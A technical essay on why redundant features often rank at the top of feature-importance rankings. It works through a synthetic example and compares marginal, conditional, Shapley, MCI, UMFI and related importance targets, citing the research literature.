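# Redundant features at the top of feature-importance rankings: real signal or attribution artefact

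## Informative, redundant and noise features, and what a ranking does with them

Feature-importance methods score how much each input of a predictive model matters. The inputs, called features, are columns of a data table, such as a patient's age or a star's brightness through one filter. The label is the column to predict, such as a diagnosis or the type of astronomical object. A learning algorithm uses rows containing both to produce a fitted model, a fixed function that turns feature values into a prediction. Sorting the features from highest to lowest score gives an importance ranking.

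Some people use rankings to explain a model they already run, and others use them to choose features, because every extra column costs money to measure or slows down training. Many want to learn something about the world. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) described gene studies with 6,000 to 60,000 measured variables and usually fewer than 100 patients, in which researchers rank individual genes to find drug leads. They also warned that the top-ranked variables usually make a poor set of inputs for a predictor, particularly when the variables are redundant.

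*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the resulting confusion. A data scientist trains a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on 731 observations of daily bike rentals with 12 features. The model is good, with an R² of 0.90 on test data. She runs two importance methods. Both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data in the top six, but in different orders, and she can't tell which order describes bike rentals.

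*Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) lists three common kinds of feature-importance score, based on trees, permutation and SHAP. Linear models provide a fourth kind.

- Impurity importance adds up how much a tree model's splits on a feature reduce the mixture of labels, or the variance of a numerical label, within the groups they create.
- Permutation importance is the rise in a fitted model's error when someone shuffles the values in one feature's column.
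- SHAP divides each single prediction among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory, and a ranking usually averages the absolute size of each feature's shares.
- Coefficient methods take the weights of a linear model and rank features by the absolute size of the weight, after putting all features on a common scale.

### Kinds of feature

Researchers often check whether a ranking is right by generating data in which they know each column's role. The *make_classification* function in the Python library scikit-learn produces 20 columns by default. Two are informative, two are randomly weighted sums of the informative ones, and 16 are random noise.

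In synthetic data of this kind, an informative feature predicts the label. A redundant feature is a function of informative features, usually a linear combination, so it adds no information once those features are known. A noise feature, or probe, consists of random numbers generated independently of the label and all other features.

Redundancy can be exact or noisy. An exactly redundant column is a combination of the sources, which determine its every value. Adding independent noise to that combination makes the redundancy noisy. The sources then no longer determine the column's values, but the column still adds no information about the label once the sources are known, because the only new thing in it is noise.

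A proxy is a feature that is informative about the label only through other features it is associated with. Every redundant feature that carries any signal is a proxy in this sense. Many proxies are measurements that happen to vary with other features, not columns computed from them.

Usage varies a lot between authors, and this matters when reading a result such as "a noise feature came first".

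- Kamalov, Sulieman and Cherukuri (2022), in *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection*, make each redundant feature from a single relevant one, by negating it or rescaling it.
- *Maximum Relevance and Minimum Redundancy Feature Selection Methods* (2019), a marketing benchmark, mixes 10 informative features with 20 linear combinations, 20 nonlinear combinations and 20 irrelevant columns.
- Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, call a feature redundant when it enters the label's formula through an average with its partner. They reserve "proxy" for a correlated feature outside the formula.
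- Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, call everything outside the formula noise, including features that correlate at 0.8 with the ones inside it.

### The running example

A small artificial data set is enough to show the problem. X1 and X2 are independent standard normal variables (bell-shaped, mean 0, variance 1). The label is their sum plus some noise:

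Y = X1 + X2 + ε, with Var(ε) = 0.5.

The redundant feature is R = (X1 + X2)/√2. Dividing by √2 keeps its variance at 1, so R has no scale advantage over X1 or X2. The noise feature N is also standard normal. In the noisy variant, R' = R + δ replaces R, where δ is independent noise with variance 0.25.

The variance of Y is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and nobody can predict the 0.5 that comes from ε. The best possible predictor therefore explains 2/2.5, or 80%, of the variance.

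| Feature | Construction | Role | Share of Var(Y) it explains alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | standard normal | informative | 40% |
| X2 | standard normal | informative | 40% |
| R | (X1 + X2)/√2 | exactly redundant | 80% |
| R' | R + δ | noisily redundant | 64% |
| N | standard normal | noise | 0% |

R does not appear in the formula for Y, but on its own it predicts Y twice as well as either X1 or X2, which do appear, and exactly as well as the two together. Even with its added noise, R' predicts Y better than X1 or X2 alone. Many importance methods will rank R first, and someone who built the data and knows that R is not in the formula may well conclude that the method is broken.

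### No new information, but possibly all of the old

A redundant feature can't add information to its sources for a simple reason: anyone who holds X1 and X2 can compute R without looking at any more data. Information theory has a precise form of this. The mutual information I(A;B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and for any function f of the sources,

I(f(X1, X2); Y) ≤ I(X1, X2; Y).

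Processing can preserve or lose information about the label, but it cannot add any. The same bound holds for R', since δ is independent of Y.

The bound limits R to the information about Y that its sources contain, but R may contain all of it. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) splits the information that two inputs contain about a label into a part unique to each, a part both share, and a synergistic part available only from the two together. Treat the pair (X1, X2) as one input and R as the other. The information R adds once the pair is known equals R's unique part plus the synergistic part. That sum is zero and neither part can be negative, so both are zero, and all the information R contains about Y is shared with the pair.

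How much information R carries about the label depends on how the label is defined. Here Y depends on X1 and X2 only through their sum, and R is that sum rescaled, so R keeps all their information about Y. If the label had been X1 − X2 + ε, R would have been useless, because the sum and difference of two independent standard normal variables are independent. A column is called redundant because of how it was constructed, whether or not it helps predict the label.

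So "R carries information about the label" and "R is merely a proxy" are both true. The first is about what R adds when nothing else is known, and the second is about what it adds when X1 and X2 are already known. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives a similar example in a chain where X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise, and Y is X3 plus noise, with every noise term of variance 1. Used alone, X1 removes 1 unit of squared prediction error, X2 removes 2 and X3 removes 3. Once X3 is available, the other two add nothing, so both are proxies. Yet X1 is the start of the chain, so knowing that a feature is merely a proxy for prediction given the other columns does not settle what causes what.

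Exact redundancy also means that any one of X1, X2 and R can be computed from the other two. For example, X2 equals √2·R − X1. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) introduced a distinction that covers this case. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it loses information about the label even when all the others stay. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but does help alongside some subset of the others. With X1, X2 and R all in the table, none of the three is strongly relevant, since any two of them determine the third. If R' replaces R, X1 and X2 become strongly relevant, while R' is only weakly relevant.

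The data can't even show which column was generated first. Someone could generate R and an independent standard normal D, set Y = √2·R + ε, and then compute X1 = (R + D)/√2 and X2 = (R − D)/√2. The table would have exactly the same distribution, but R would be the informative feature and X1 would be a derived one.

### Three readings of a high rank

Suppose, then, that R comes out on top. There are three things this could mean, and more than one can hold at once.

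**Inherited signal.** R scores high because it holds a lot of information about Y, all of it from X1 and X2. This explains at least part of a simulation result from Fröhlich and colleagues that looks like a failure of the method. They set Y = X1 + X2 + ε, this time with noise of variance 1, and added three features outside the formula that correlated at 0.8 with X1, with X2 and with each other. X1 and X2 correlated at only 0.5. Averaged over 1,000 runs, a random forest's impurity importance ranked the three added features above both real inputs. That order can be predicted from the correlations with Y, which are 0.80 for each added feature and 0.75 for X1 and X2. When Fröhlich and colleagues raised the correlation between X1 and X2 to 0.8 as well, the correlations with Y became about 0.75 for the added features and 0.84 for the real inputs, and the real inputs ranked first.

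Inherited signal also explains much of what Kamalov and colleagues found when they tested four standard selection methods on a logic-circuit data set. The data set had 4 relevant features, their 4 negations, 2 scrambled copies of the label and 90 irrelevant columns. The methods separated relevant from irrelevant features fairly well but struggled to separate relevant from redundant ones. With 50 rows and a procedure that repeatedly drops the weakest feature, the only column with a median rank in the top four was a negation. A negated yes/no column holds the same information as the original, so it is hard to see what basis a method could have had for ranking one above the other.

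R may also present the signal in a form that is easier for the model to use. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so separating high values of X1 + X2 from low ones using X1 and X2 takes many small splits that approximate a diagonal line with a staircase. A single split on R can separate them. Guyon and Elisseeff illustrated the same geometry with two classes centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and independent noise in each variable. The average of the two variables separates these classes √2 times better than either variable alone.

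Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, ranked 25 features for sorting 3.65 million astronomical objects into stars, galaxies and quasars. Ten of the top twelve were features they had computed from the raw measurements, many of them "colours", meaning the difference between an object's brightness in two bands. None of the five raw optical brightnesses made the top twelve. A colour is a linear combination of brightnesses, so it adds no information, but it lets a tree split along a direction that single brightnesses don't provide. The computed features improved the score much less than their ranks suggest. Without redshift (a measure of how far an object's light has stretched), adding all of them to the 10 raw features raised the score from 0.9507 to 0.9551, where 1 is perfect. With redshift included, the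 raw features alone matched the full set at 0.9830.

An **attribution artefact** is credit that comes from the method or the training procedure rather than from the quantity the reader thinks the ranking measures. Ewald and colleagues construct a pure case in which X1 is independent of Y, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the model predicts X1 − X2. That prediction is always zero, so the model ignores both features in practice. When X1 is shuffled, the two copies no longer cancel and the expected squared error rises from 1 to 3. X1 therefore receives a permutation importance of 2, even though it contains no information about Y.

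That model is contrived, but the mechanism is general. Shuffling R while leaving X1 and X2 in place produces rows that never occur in the data, because they violate R = (X1 + X2)/√2. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) points out that, for nearly redundant pairs, the loss from these atypical combinations need not fade as the correlation approaches 1.

A single ranking usually doesn't show which reading applies. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) describes an experiment that kept the informative features, the label formula and the train/test split fixed, added two redundant and two nuisance columns, and trained a second neural network. The SHAP importances changed substantially, and summing the pieces did not recover the original values. This could be because credit moved to columns that share the signal, or because the second network learned a different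 function.

Sources also disagree about whether inherited credit is a mistake. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen write that giving a proxy part of the credit for shared information "is not an error" when the chosen measure is meant to divide that information. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) objects that some measures score a predictor with a coefficient of zero nearly as high as the real predictor when the two correlate strongly, and treats this as a fundamental problem that makes those measures unfit for use. The objection is weak for R, because Y = √2·R + ε is as correct as the original formula and includes R with a nonzero coefficient. It is much stronger for R', because once X1 and X2 are in the table, the best predictor of Y is X1 + X2, which does not include R'.

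## Deciding what the ranking is meant to measure

Whether a feature's importance score is signal or artefact depends on the target, meaning the quantity the score is supposed to equal. In the running example, the noisily redundant feature R' scores 1.6 on one standard definition of importance, 0.756 on another and 0 on a third. All three values are exact, with no fitted model or sampling error involved. If a method reports 0.756 for R', that score is exactly right when the target is the second quantity, but entirely an artefact when the target is the third.

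Yasenov and Adams-Cohen write ψ for the target's true value, φ for the value the fitted models would give with unlimited test data, and φ̂ for the number computed from a real test sample. The error is then

ψ − φ̂ = (ψ − φ) + (φ − φ̂).

The first difference arises because a model trained on limited rows is imperfect, and the second because the test sample is finite. If the method estimates a different quantity from the one the reader wants, more data won't correct the mismatch.

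### The data or one fitted model

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a scientist who ranks genes to learn about a disease with an engineer who checks a model. If two genes contain the same information about the disease, the scientist should count them as equally important. The engineer cares only about the one the model uses.

In the running example, the predictors X1 + X2 and √2·R give the same prediction on every row, but the first uses only X1 and X2, while the second uses only R. They therefore differ completely in model reliance, which is how much one fitted model's output or error depends on a feature.

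In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) required that each feature have the same importance in a model with perfect predictions as in the data. They proved that no score with SHAP's defining properties can meet this requirement unless the features have no value at all. The proof uses duplicated information, such as a person's height in centimetres and in inches, where a model may use only one of the two columns.

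### Five targets

Four targets that describe the data, as opposed to one model, start from a single function. For any set S of features,

v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S]),

which is the variance of the best prediction of Y from S. It also equals the reduction in mean squared error compared with always guessing the mean of Y. With no features it is 0, and it can't fall when S grows. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use it to define the first four targets below and match them to practical decisions.

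- Marginal importance is v({j}), the variance that feature j explains alone. It suits screening, or finding a cheap measurement that could stand in for a full set.
- Conditional importance is v(all) − v(all except j), the loss from dropping j while every other column stays. It tells someone who already has the other measurements whether j is worth paying for.
- Shapley importance is the average of the gain v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all orders in which the features could enter, where S contains the features ahead of j. With p features, this equals the sum over all sets S without j of |S|!(p − |S| − 1)!/p! · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]. The scores add up to v(all), so it suits someone dividing credit among several measurements of the same thing.
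- Structural importance is 1 if no function of the other features equals E[Y | all], and 0 otherwise. It answers whether the best predictor needs j at all.
- Causal importance is the largest distance between P(Y | do(Xj = x)) and P(Y | do(Xj = x′)) over all pairs of values x and x′. The notation do(Xj = x) means that someone sets Xj to x from outside. It answers whether changing j would change Y.

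Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study how inputs drive a computer model's output, divide each of these quantities by v(all) and call the results first-order Sobol' indices, total Sobol' indices and Shapley effects (Cho and Joseph, 2026, *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*). The SHAP literature also uses "marginal" and "conditional", but for two ways of filling in the features outside S. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats these as different targets, neither better in general.

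Different procedures can measure the same target. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that two very different calculations both give conditional importance. One refits the model without feature j and records the rise in squared error. The other keeps the best predictor, redraws j from its distribution given the other features, and halves the resulting rise in squared error.

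### The running example under each target

The first step is to find v for every set of features.

| Features in S | v(S) with R in the table | v(S) with R' in the table |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X1 alone, or X2 alone | 1 | 1 |
| the redundant feature alone | 2 | 1.6 |
| X1 and X2 | 2 | 2 |
| X1 (or X2) and the redundant feature | 2 | 1.667 |
| all three | 2 | 2 |

Only two entries need calculation. R' has variance 1.25 and covariance √2 with Y, so alone it explains (√2)²/1.25 = 1.6 of Y's variance. For the pair X1 and R', subtracting X1/√2 from R' leaves X2/√2 + δ, which has variance 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Its covariance with X2 is 1/√2, so it explains 0.5/0.75 = 0.667 of X2's variance. Adding the 1 that X1 contributes gives 1.667.

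The table gives a marginal importance of 1 for X1, 1 for X2 and 2 for R. Conditional importance is 2 − 2 = 0 for all three, because any two columns determine the third. Shapley importance is calculated from the gains in all six orders.

| Order of entry | Gain from X1 | Gain from X2 | Gain from R |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X1, R, X2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X2, X1, R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X2, R, X1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
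| R, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| R, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The steps are the same for R'. It enters first in a third of the orders and gains 1.6. In another third it enters second, after either X1 or X2, and gains 0.667. In the final third it enters last and gains nothing. The average is (1.6 + 0.667 + 0)/3 = 0.756. X1 gains 1 when it enters first, 1 when it enters second after X2, 0.067 when it enters second after R', and 0.333 when it enters last. Weighted by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, these gains average 0.622.

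| Target | X1 and X2, each (table with R) | R | X1 and X2, each (table with R') | R' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.756 |
| Structural | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if X1 and X2 came first | yes | no | yes | no |

R' leads two of these rankings even though it adds nothing once X1 and X2 are in the table, and it comes last in the others. The rankings disagree because they measure different things, not because of estimation error, so a larger sample would not remove the disagreement. If R' tops a well-estimated Shapley ranking, it contains a lot of information about Y. Checking whether that information is unique to R' requires a ranking with a different target.

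The zeros for R also need careful interpretation. All three columns in that table have a conditional importance of zero, although together they explain 80% of the variance of Y. Each zero means only that the column can be removed without loss if the other two stay, so deleting every column that scores zero would remove all three and lose the variance they explain.

No formula built on v can fill in the causal row, because the answer depends on which columns came first, and we can't determine that from the data. If X1 and X2 came first, raising X1 by one unit raises Y by one unit on average, and overwriting R afterwards doesn't change Y. If R came first, raising R by one unit raises Y by one unit on average, and overwriting X1 afterwards doesn't change Y.

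Marginal importance can also miss features that matter. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen take Y = ZW + ε, with Z and W independent standard normal variables, and add Q, a proxy for Z with correlation ρ. All three features have zero marginal importance because the sign of each one's effect depends on another feature. Conditional importance is 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. Averaging over the six orders in which the features can enter gives Q a Shapley importance of ρ²/6, because Q adds ρ² only when it enters after W and before Z.

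### Strong and weak relevance

A strongly relevant feature has positive conditional importance, while a weakly relevant one has zero conditional importance but a positive gain in some order. Since gains can't be negative, Shapley importance is positive for both grades and zero only for irrelevant features. This holds only as far as v can detect relevance, since v reflects only the mean of Y. A Shapley ranking therefore separates R' from the noise feature N but not from X1, whereas conditional importance separates R' from X1 but not from N.

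Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, use an example to show why one grade of relevance is not enough. Five binary features satisfy X4 = not X2 and X5 = not X3, and the label is 1 when exactly one of X1 and X2 is 1. X1 is strongly relevant, X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant. Kohavi and John checked four earlier definitions of relevance against this case. Under one, all five features were relevant, and under another, none were. The other two put X2 and X4 in the same class as the irrelevant X3 and X5. Shapley importance gives X1 two thirds of the explained variance, X2 and X4 a sixth each, and X3 and X5 nothing.

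Exact linear redundancy is common in real tables too. Analysts often encode a colour with four values as four 0/1 columns, one for each value. Each column equals 1 minus the sum of the other three, so none can be strongly relevant, however much colour matters.

You can't tell from either grade of relevance whether a particular learner should use a feature. In another of Kohavi and John's examples, the label is "(X1 and X2) or X3" and the learner can only join conditions with "and". All three features are strongly relevant, but this learner does best using X3 alone, which is right 87.5% of the time.

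### When the notions agree

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) ask instead what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. They call each precise answer a null importance and compare five.

- Functional null: the prediction function never changes when only j changes, even at combinations of values that don't occur in the data.
- Marginal null: j and Y are independent.
- Conditional null: j and Y are independent given all the other features.
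- Risk-based null: dropping j doesn't raise the lowest error that a chosen class of models can reach.
- Causal null: setting j to a different value doesn't change the distribution of Y.

They then prove sufficient conditions for one null to imply another. Two notions may still agree when a condition fails, but agreement is not guaranteed.

| Notions | Sufficient condition | Why redundancy gets in the way |
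|---|---|---|
| Functional and conditional | Y is an exact, smooth enough function of the features, and the other features don't determine j | X1, X2 and R each follow from the other two |
| Risk-based and conditional | the model class can represent the true distribution of Y with and without j, and only that distribution minimises the loss | a limited model may need the redundant column's form |
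| Marginal and causal | someone assigns j at random | X1 and X2 determine R and also affect Y |
| Conditional null implies marginal null | j is independent of all other features | R depends on its sources |

In the first row, the question "does the function use R?" has no single answer because R is redundant. Changing a in the predictor (1 − a)(X1 + X2) + a√2·R doesn't change its output on any real data row. At a = 0 it ignores R, at a = 1 it ignores X1 and X2, and in between it uses all three. Each feature is conditionally null for every value of a. Raskutti and colleagues make the same point with two identical columns and the function ½X1 + ½X2.

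The second row shows how a column with no new information can still be indispensable to a model. Let X1 be uniform between −1 and 1, let X2 = X1², and let Y = X2. X2 adds no information about Y once X1 is known. But a linear model with X2 predicts Y perfectly, and without X2 it can do no better than predict the mean. The risk-based notion therefore justifies ranking a redundant feature first for such a model, even though the feature should score zero under the conditional notion.

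When a simulation draws X1 and X2 independently, they meet the third row's condition, random assignment, so their marginal importance reflects a causal effect. Nobody assigned R at random, so its marginal importance of 2 doesn't show what would happen if someone changed it. The opposite error is also possible, because a feature at the start of a causal chain can be conditionally null even though changing it changes Y.

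The converse of the fourth implication is false. For example, if a label is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match, each coin alone is independent of the label, although the two together determine it.

Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish the null a method targets from the null a zero score establishes. Shapley values average a feature's gain over many sets, so a conditionally null feature can still score above zero. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, Zheng and Raskutti calculate Shapley values of 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6 for X1, X2 and X3, although X1 and X2 add nothing once X3 is known. Their remedy, MinShap, takes a feature's smallest gain over all sets instead of the average. In the running example, this gives 0 for R' and 0.067 for X1 and X2, which correctly marks R' as dispensable. Their proof requires that a feature that adds nothing to one set still adds nothing after more features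 join that set. The two coins violate this condition, and MinShap scores both zero.

### Should a redundant column change the other scores?

Without R in the table, X1's Shapley importance and conditional importance are both 1. Adding R cuts the Shapley importance to 0.5 and the conditional importance to 0, although X1 and its relation to Y haven't changed. These drops are correct for someone dividing credit or pruning columns, but Catav and colleagues argue that they are a defect for a scientist.

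Their example has three independent yes/no features and the label "f1 and (f2 or f3)", with mutual information as v. The Shapley values are 0.65 for f1 and 0.15 for each of the others. After they add three extra copies of f1, each copy scores 0.15, while f2 and f3 rise to 0.18 and rank highest. If a scientist suspected one biological mechanism and so measured many proteins connected with it, the extra measurements would push those proteins down the ranking.

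Catav and colleagues propose three axioms. A feature's importance must be at least its conditional importance. Removing other features must never raise it. Among all scores that satisfy these two conditions, the right one is the smallest. Exactly one formula fits, which they call marginal contribution importance (MCI):

MCI(j) = the largest value of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all sets S.

Copying a feature leaves every MCI score unchanged. In the running example, MCI scores X1 and X2 at 1 each, with or without a redundant column, and scores R at 2 and R' at 1.6. Catav and colleagues tested MCI on 50 genes from 571 breast-cancer patients by adding three copies of the top-ranked gene. Under Shapley values, the gene that had ranked third then moved into first place, while MCI's top five stayed the same.

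Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, extend the requirement from copies to any column computable from the existing ones. Under their invariance axiom, adding such a column must not change the score of any feature already there. MCI doesn't always satisfy this stronger requirement. Suppose Y = X1 + ε, so X2 is irrelevant and its MCI is 0. Now add R = (X1 + X2)/√2. R alone explains 0.5, but R and X2 together determine X1 and explain 1. Adding R therefore raises the MCI of X2 from 0 to 0.5. X2 has become a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the label on its own but helps remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

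Harel and colleagues describe a case with the same structure. Smoking causes cancer and makes people chew gum, and doctors recommend gum for earache. In a table without a smoking column, earache helps predict cancer only when there is also a gum column, because a person who chews gum and has no earache is more likely to smoke.

Janssen and colleagues avoid this with ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI). To score a feature, they transform all the other columns to be independent of it while losing as little information about Y as possible, then measure how much the feature adds. To score X1 in the running example, they would subtract X1/√2 from R. This leaves X2/√2, which duplicates the X2 column, so the other columns explain 1 and X1 adds 1, just as it did without R. When all variables are normal and v is explained variance, as here, UMFI always equals marginal importance. The two can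 differ when features interact.

Their duplicate-feature simulation used 1,000 rows and 100 repetitions, with y = x1 + x2, a near-copy x3 of x1, and an unrelated x4. Under the axiom, x1 and x2 should score the same even though x3 nearly duplicates x1. UMFI gave them roughly equal scores when it used linear regression to remove dependence. MCI put x2 slightly ahead, as did UMFI with a second removal method. MCI also gave x4 some importance, while both versions of UMFI left it near zero. If x3 had been an exact copy of x1, Shapley importance would have been 0.5 for x1, 1 for x2 and 0.5 for x3.

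One drawback of invariance is that the scores no longer add up to the variance explained. MCI and UMFI each total 4 in the table with R, although only 2 is available. Another is that every copy of a strong feature keeps its full score, so a short list taken from the top may contain the same information several times.

MCI needs a model for every subset of features, so Janssen and colleagues could score only 19 features with it in one hour. Limiting the size of the subsets raised this to 130, and UMFI reached 3,000 to 4,000. But UMFI's scores varied far more between repetitions, and on a hydrology data set whose features shared more information, neither of its two transformations fully removed the dependence between them.

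Reyero Lobo and colleagues start from an opposite axiom, under which a feature scores zero exactly when it adds nothing to the others. No method can satisfy both axioms, because when R is added, invariance keeps X1's score above zero and the opposite axiom requires it to drop to zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. That doesn't resolve the conflict over R', which must score zero under their axiom but gets 1.6 from UMFI. They accept that the choice of axiom depends on the purpose. In a model of house prices, for example, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, so someone interested in unique contributions would discount both, while someone who only wants good predictors would not.

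A similar idea in linear regression is the "exclusion property", which says that an input with a coefficient of zero should have an importance of zero. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) extends this property to nonlinear models. Proportional marginal effects still divide all the explained variance among the inputs, but they weight the orders of entry so that a proxy like R' gets nothing. Cho and Joseph compare them with Shapley effects using y = x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3, where x3 correlates with x1 at 0.9. The Shapley effect of x3 is 0.2028 of the total, and its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005.

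In the running example, this rule gives X1 and X2 a score of 1 each and R' a score of 0, as many people would expect from the formula for Y. Exact redundancy violates Cho and Joseph's assumption that only one smallest sufficient set exists. When R is in the table, R alone is enough for the best prediction, and so are X1 and X2 together. If someone applies the rule anyway, including its provision for sets whose removal does not worsen the prediction, R receives all 2 units and X1 and X2 receive none. Adding even a little independent noise to R gives the 2 units back to X1 and X2 and leaves R with none.

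## Calculating how strong a redundant feature should be

R explains twice as much of Y's variance as X1 does because of how it weights X1 and X2. A short calculation gives the corresponding figure, called marginal importance, for any linear combination of informative features, before anyone trains a model or chooses an importance method.

### The angle between two lists of weights

Call the informative features the sources. Let X1, …, Xk be independent sources with variance 1, and let the label be

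Y = β1X1 + … + βkXk + ε.

A redundant feature, or mixture, is M = b1X1 + … + bkXk. The two lists of weights are β and b, with b·β = b1β1 + … + bkβk and |b|² = b·b.

1. The covariance of M and Y is b·β, because different sources are uncorrelated with each other and with ε.
2. The variance of M is |b|².
3. The best linear prediction of Y from M therefore explains (b·β)²/|b|².
4. All the sources together explain |β|². This is the explainable variance.

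Dividing the third quantity by the fourth gives M's share of the explainable variance:

(b·β)² / (|b|²|β|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between b and β, drawn as arrows in k dimensions. Label noise reduces every feature's R² by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order. If the sources are normal, no nonlinear prediction from M does better. With other distributions one might, and cos²θ is then a lower bound.

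A single source is the special case where b has one nonzero entry, so the share of Xj is βj²/|β|², and these shares add up to 1. In the running example, β is (1, 1). X1 is 45° away from β and accounts for half of the explainable variance, while R points in the same direction as β and accounts for all of it. A mixture's weights don't need to match β's direction very accurately. For example, 3X1 + X2 is 27° off and still accounts for 80%.

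### Correlated sources

When the sources have covariance matrix Σ, the same steps give

share of M = (bᵀΣβ)² / ((bᵀΣb)(βᵀΣβ)).

This is still a squared cosine, but Σ now defines the lengths and angles. In a regression, it is the squared correlation between a feature and the model's prediction. In *partR2*, Stoffel, Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2021) call the unsquared correlation a structure coefficient. They multiply its square by the model's R² to get inclusive R², the variance a feature explains both on its own and jointly with others. They report it next to part R², which is conditional importance as a share of the label's variance. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* treats a low regression weight with a high structure coefficient as a sign that features overlap.

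β is unknown in real data. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) gives β = Σ⁻¹τ when the features and the label Y are jointly normal, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and τ lists each feature's covariance with Y. Σ must be invertible, so it has to exclude any exactly redundant column. That column's share then follows from its own weights b.

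Positive correlation between sources reduces a mixture's advantage over any single source. Suppose k sources have equal weights in the label and every pair has correlation c. Their sum accounts for all of the explainable variance, while each source alone accounts for a fraction (1 + (k − 1)c)/k of it. With two sources, that fraction is 50% at c = 0, 75% at c = 0.5 and 100% at c = 1.

### Random mixtures and the best of many

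R makes redundant features look stronger than they usually are, because its weights match the label's. Synthetic data sets usually contain random mixtures, such as the random linear combinations generated by the scikit-learn function, and most of these have weight vectors that are not close to β in direction.

On average, a random mixture is no better than a source. Suppose b is isotropic (every direction is equally likely), as when its entries are independent standard normal draws. The squared cosines of b with any k perpendicular directions add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/k, including the one with β. The sources also average 1/k, because their k shares add up to 1. With equal label weights, every source's share is exactly 1/k.

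If we rotate the axes so that β lies along the first one, cos²θ is the square of one normal draw divided by the sum of the squares of all k draws, so it has the distribution Beta(1/2, (k − 1)/2). *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent on Smooth Functions* (2026) uses this distribution for a random search direction and a fixed gradient, with the same mean of 1/k. *Universal Beta Incidence Angles* (2026) gives it for two independent random directions, so it also holds when the label's weights are random.

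A mixture beats k equally weighted sources when cos²θ exceeds 1/k. For k = 5, the density in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) simplifies to 1.5(1 − y²), where y is the absolute cosine. The probability that y exceeds t is therefore 1 − (3t − t³)/2, which is about 0.37 at t = 1/√5. If m mixtures are independent and each has this probability p of beating every source, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^m.

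| Number of sources | One mixture beats every source | At least one of 5 does | At least one of 15 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.97 | more than 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

A single random mixture will probably be weaker than the sources, but the best of 15 will almost certainly be stronger, often by a lot. With five sources, each source accounts for 20% of the explainable variance. The median is 12% for a single random mixture, 48% for the best of 5, and 67% for the best of 15. A ranking puts the best mixture at the top, where people look first, and the poor ones below the sources.

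Mixtures whose weights all have the same sign do better still. With equal positive label weights, a mixture beats every source exactly when (b1 + … + bk)² is greater than b1² + … + bk². If no weight is negative, the left side can't be smaller, so the mixture never loses to a source. Totals, averages and indices in real tables often have weights of the same sign. With weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the mixture's share approaches 75% as k grows, while each source's share shrinks towards zero.

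### When most useful features are redundant

Redundant features also fill the top places simply because there are many of them. Suppose a data set has 5 sources and 15 mixtures, as in the synthetic benchmark Madelon, and a method ranks these 20 useful features in random order. A redundant feature then comes first 75% of the time. On average, 3.75 of the top five are redundant, and all five are redundant 19% of the time. The five sources take the top five places in one of every 15,504 rankings on average.

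A correct marginal ranking can put more redundant features at the top than a random ranking would. With equal label weights and isotropic mixtures, the five sources tie at 20%, and an average of 5.6 of the 15 mixtures score above that. In 72% of such data sets, at least five mixtures beat the sources, so the true top five contains no source. Someone who scores a method by counting the informative features in its top five would then give the correct ranking a zero.

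These figures use exact shares. With a limited number of rows, random variation in the estimated scores will separate the tied sources, so one or two may get into the top five. Uneven label weights also help the strongest source.

### Averaging noisy readings

Random mixtures top the ranking by chance, but many combinations that analysts build do so for a reason. One common reason is that several columns measure the same thing imperfectly.

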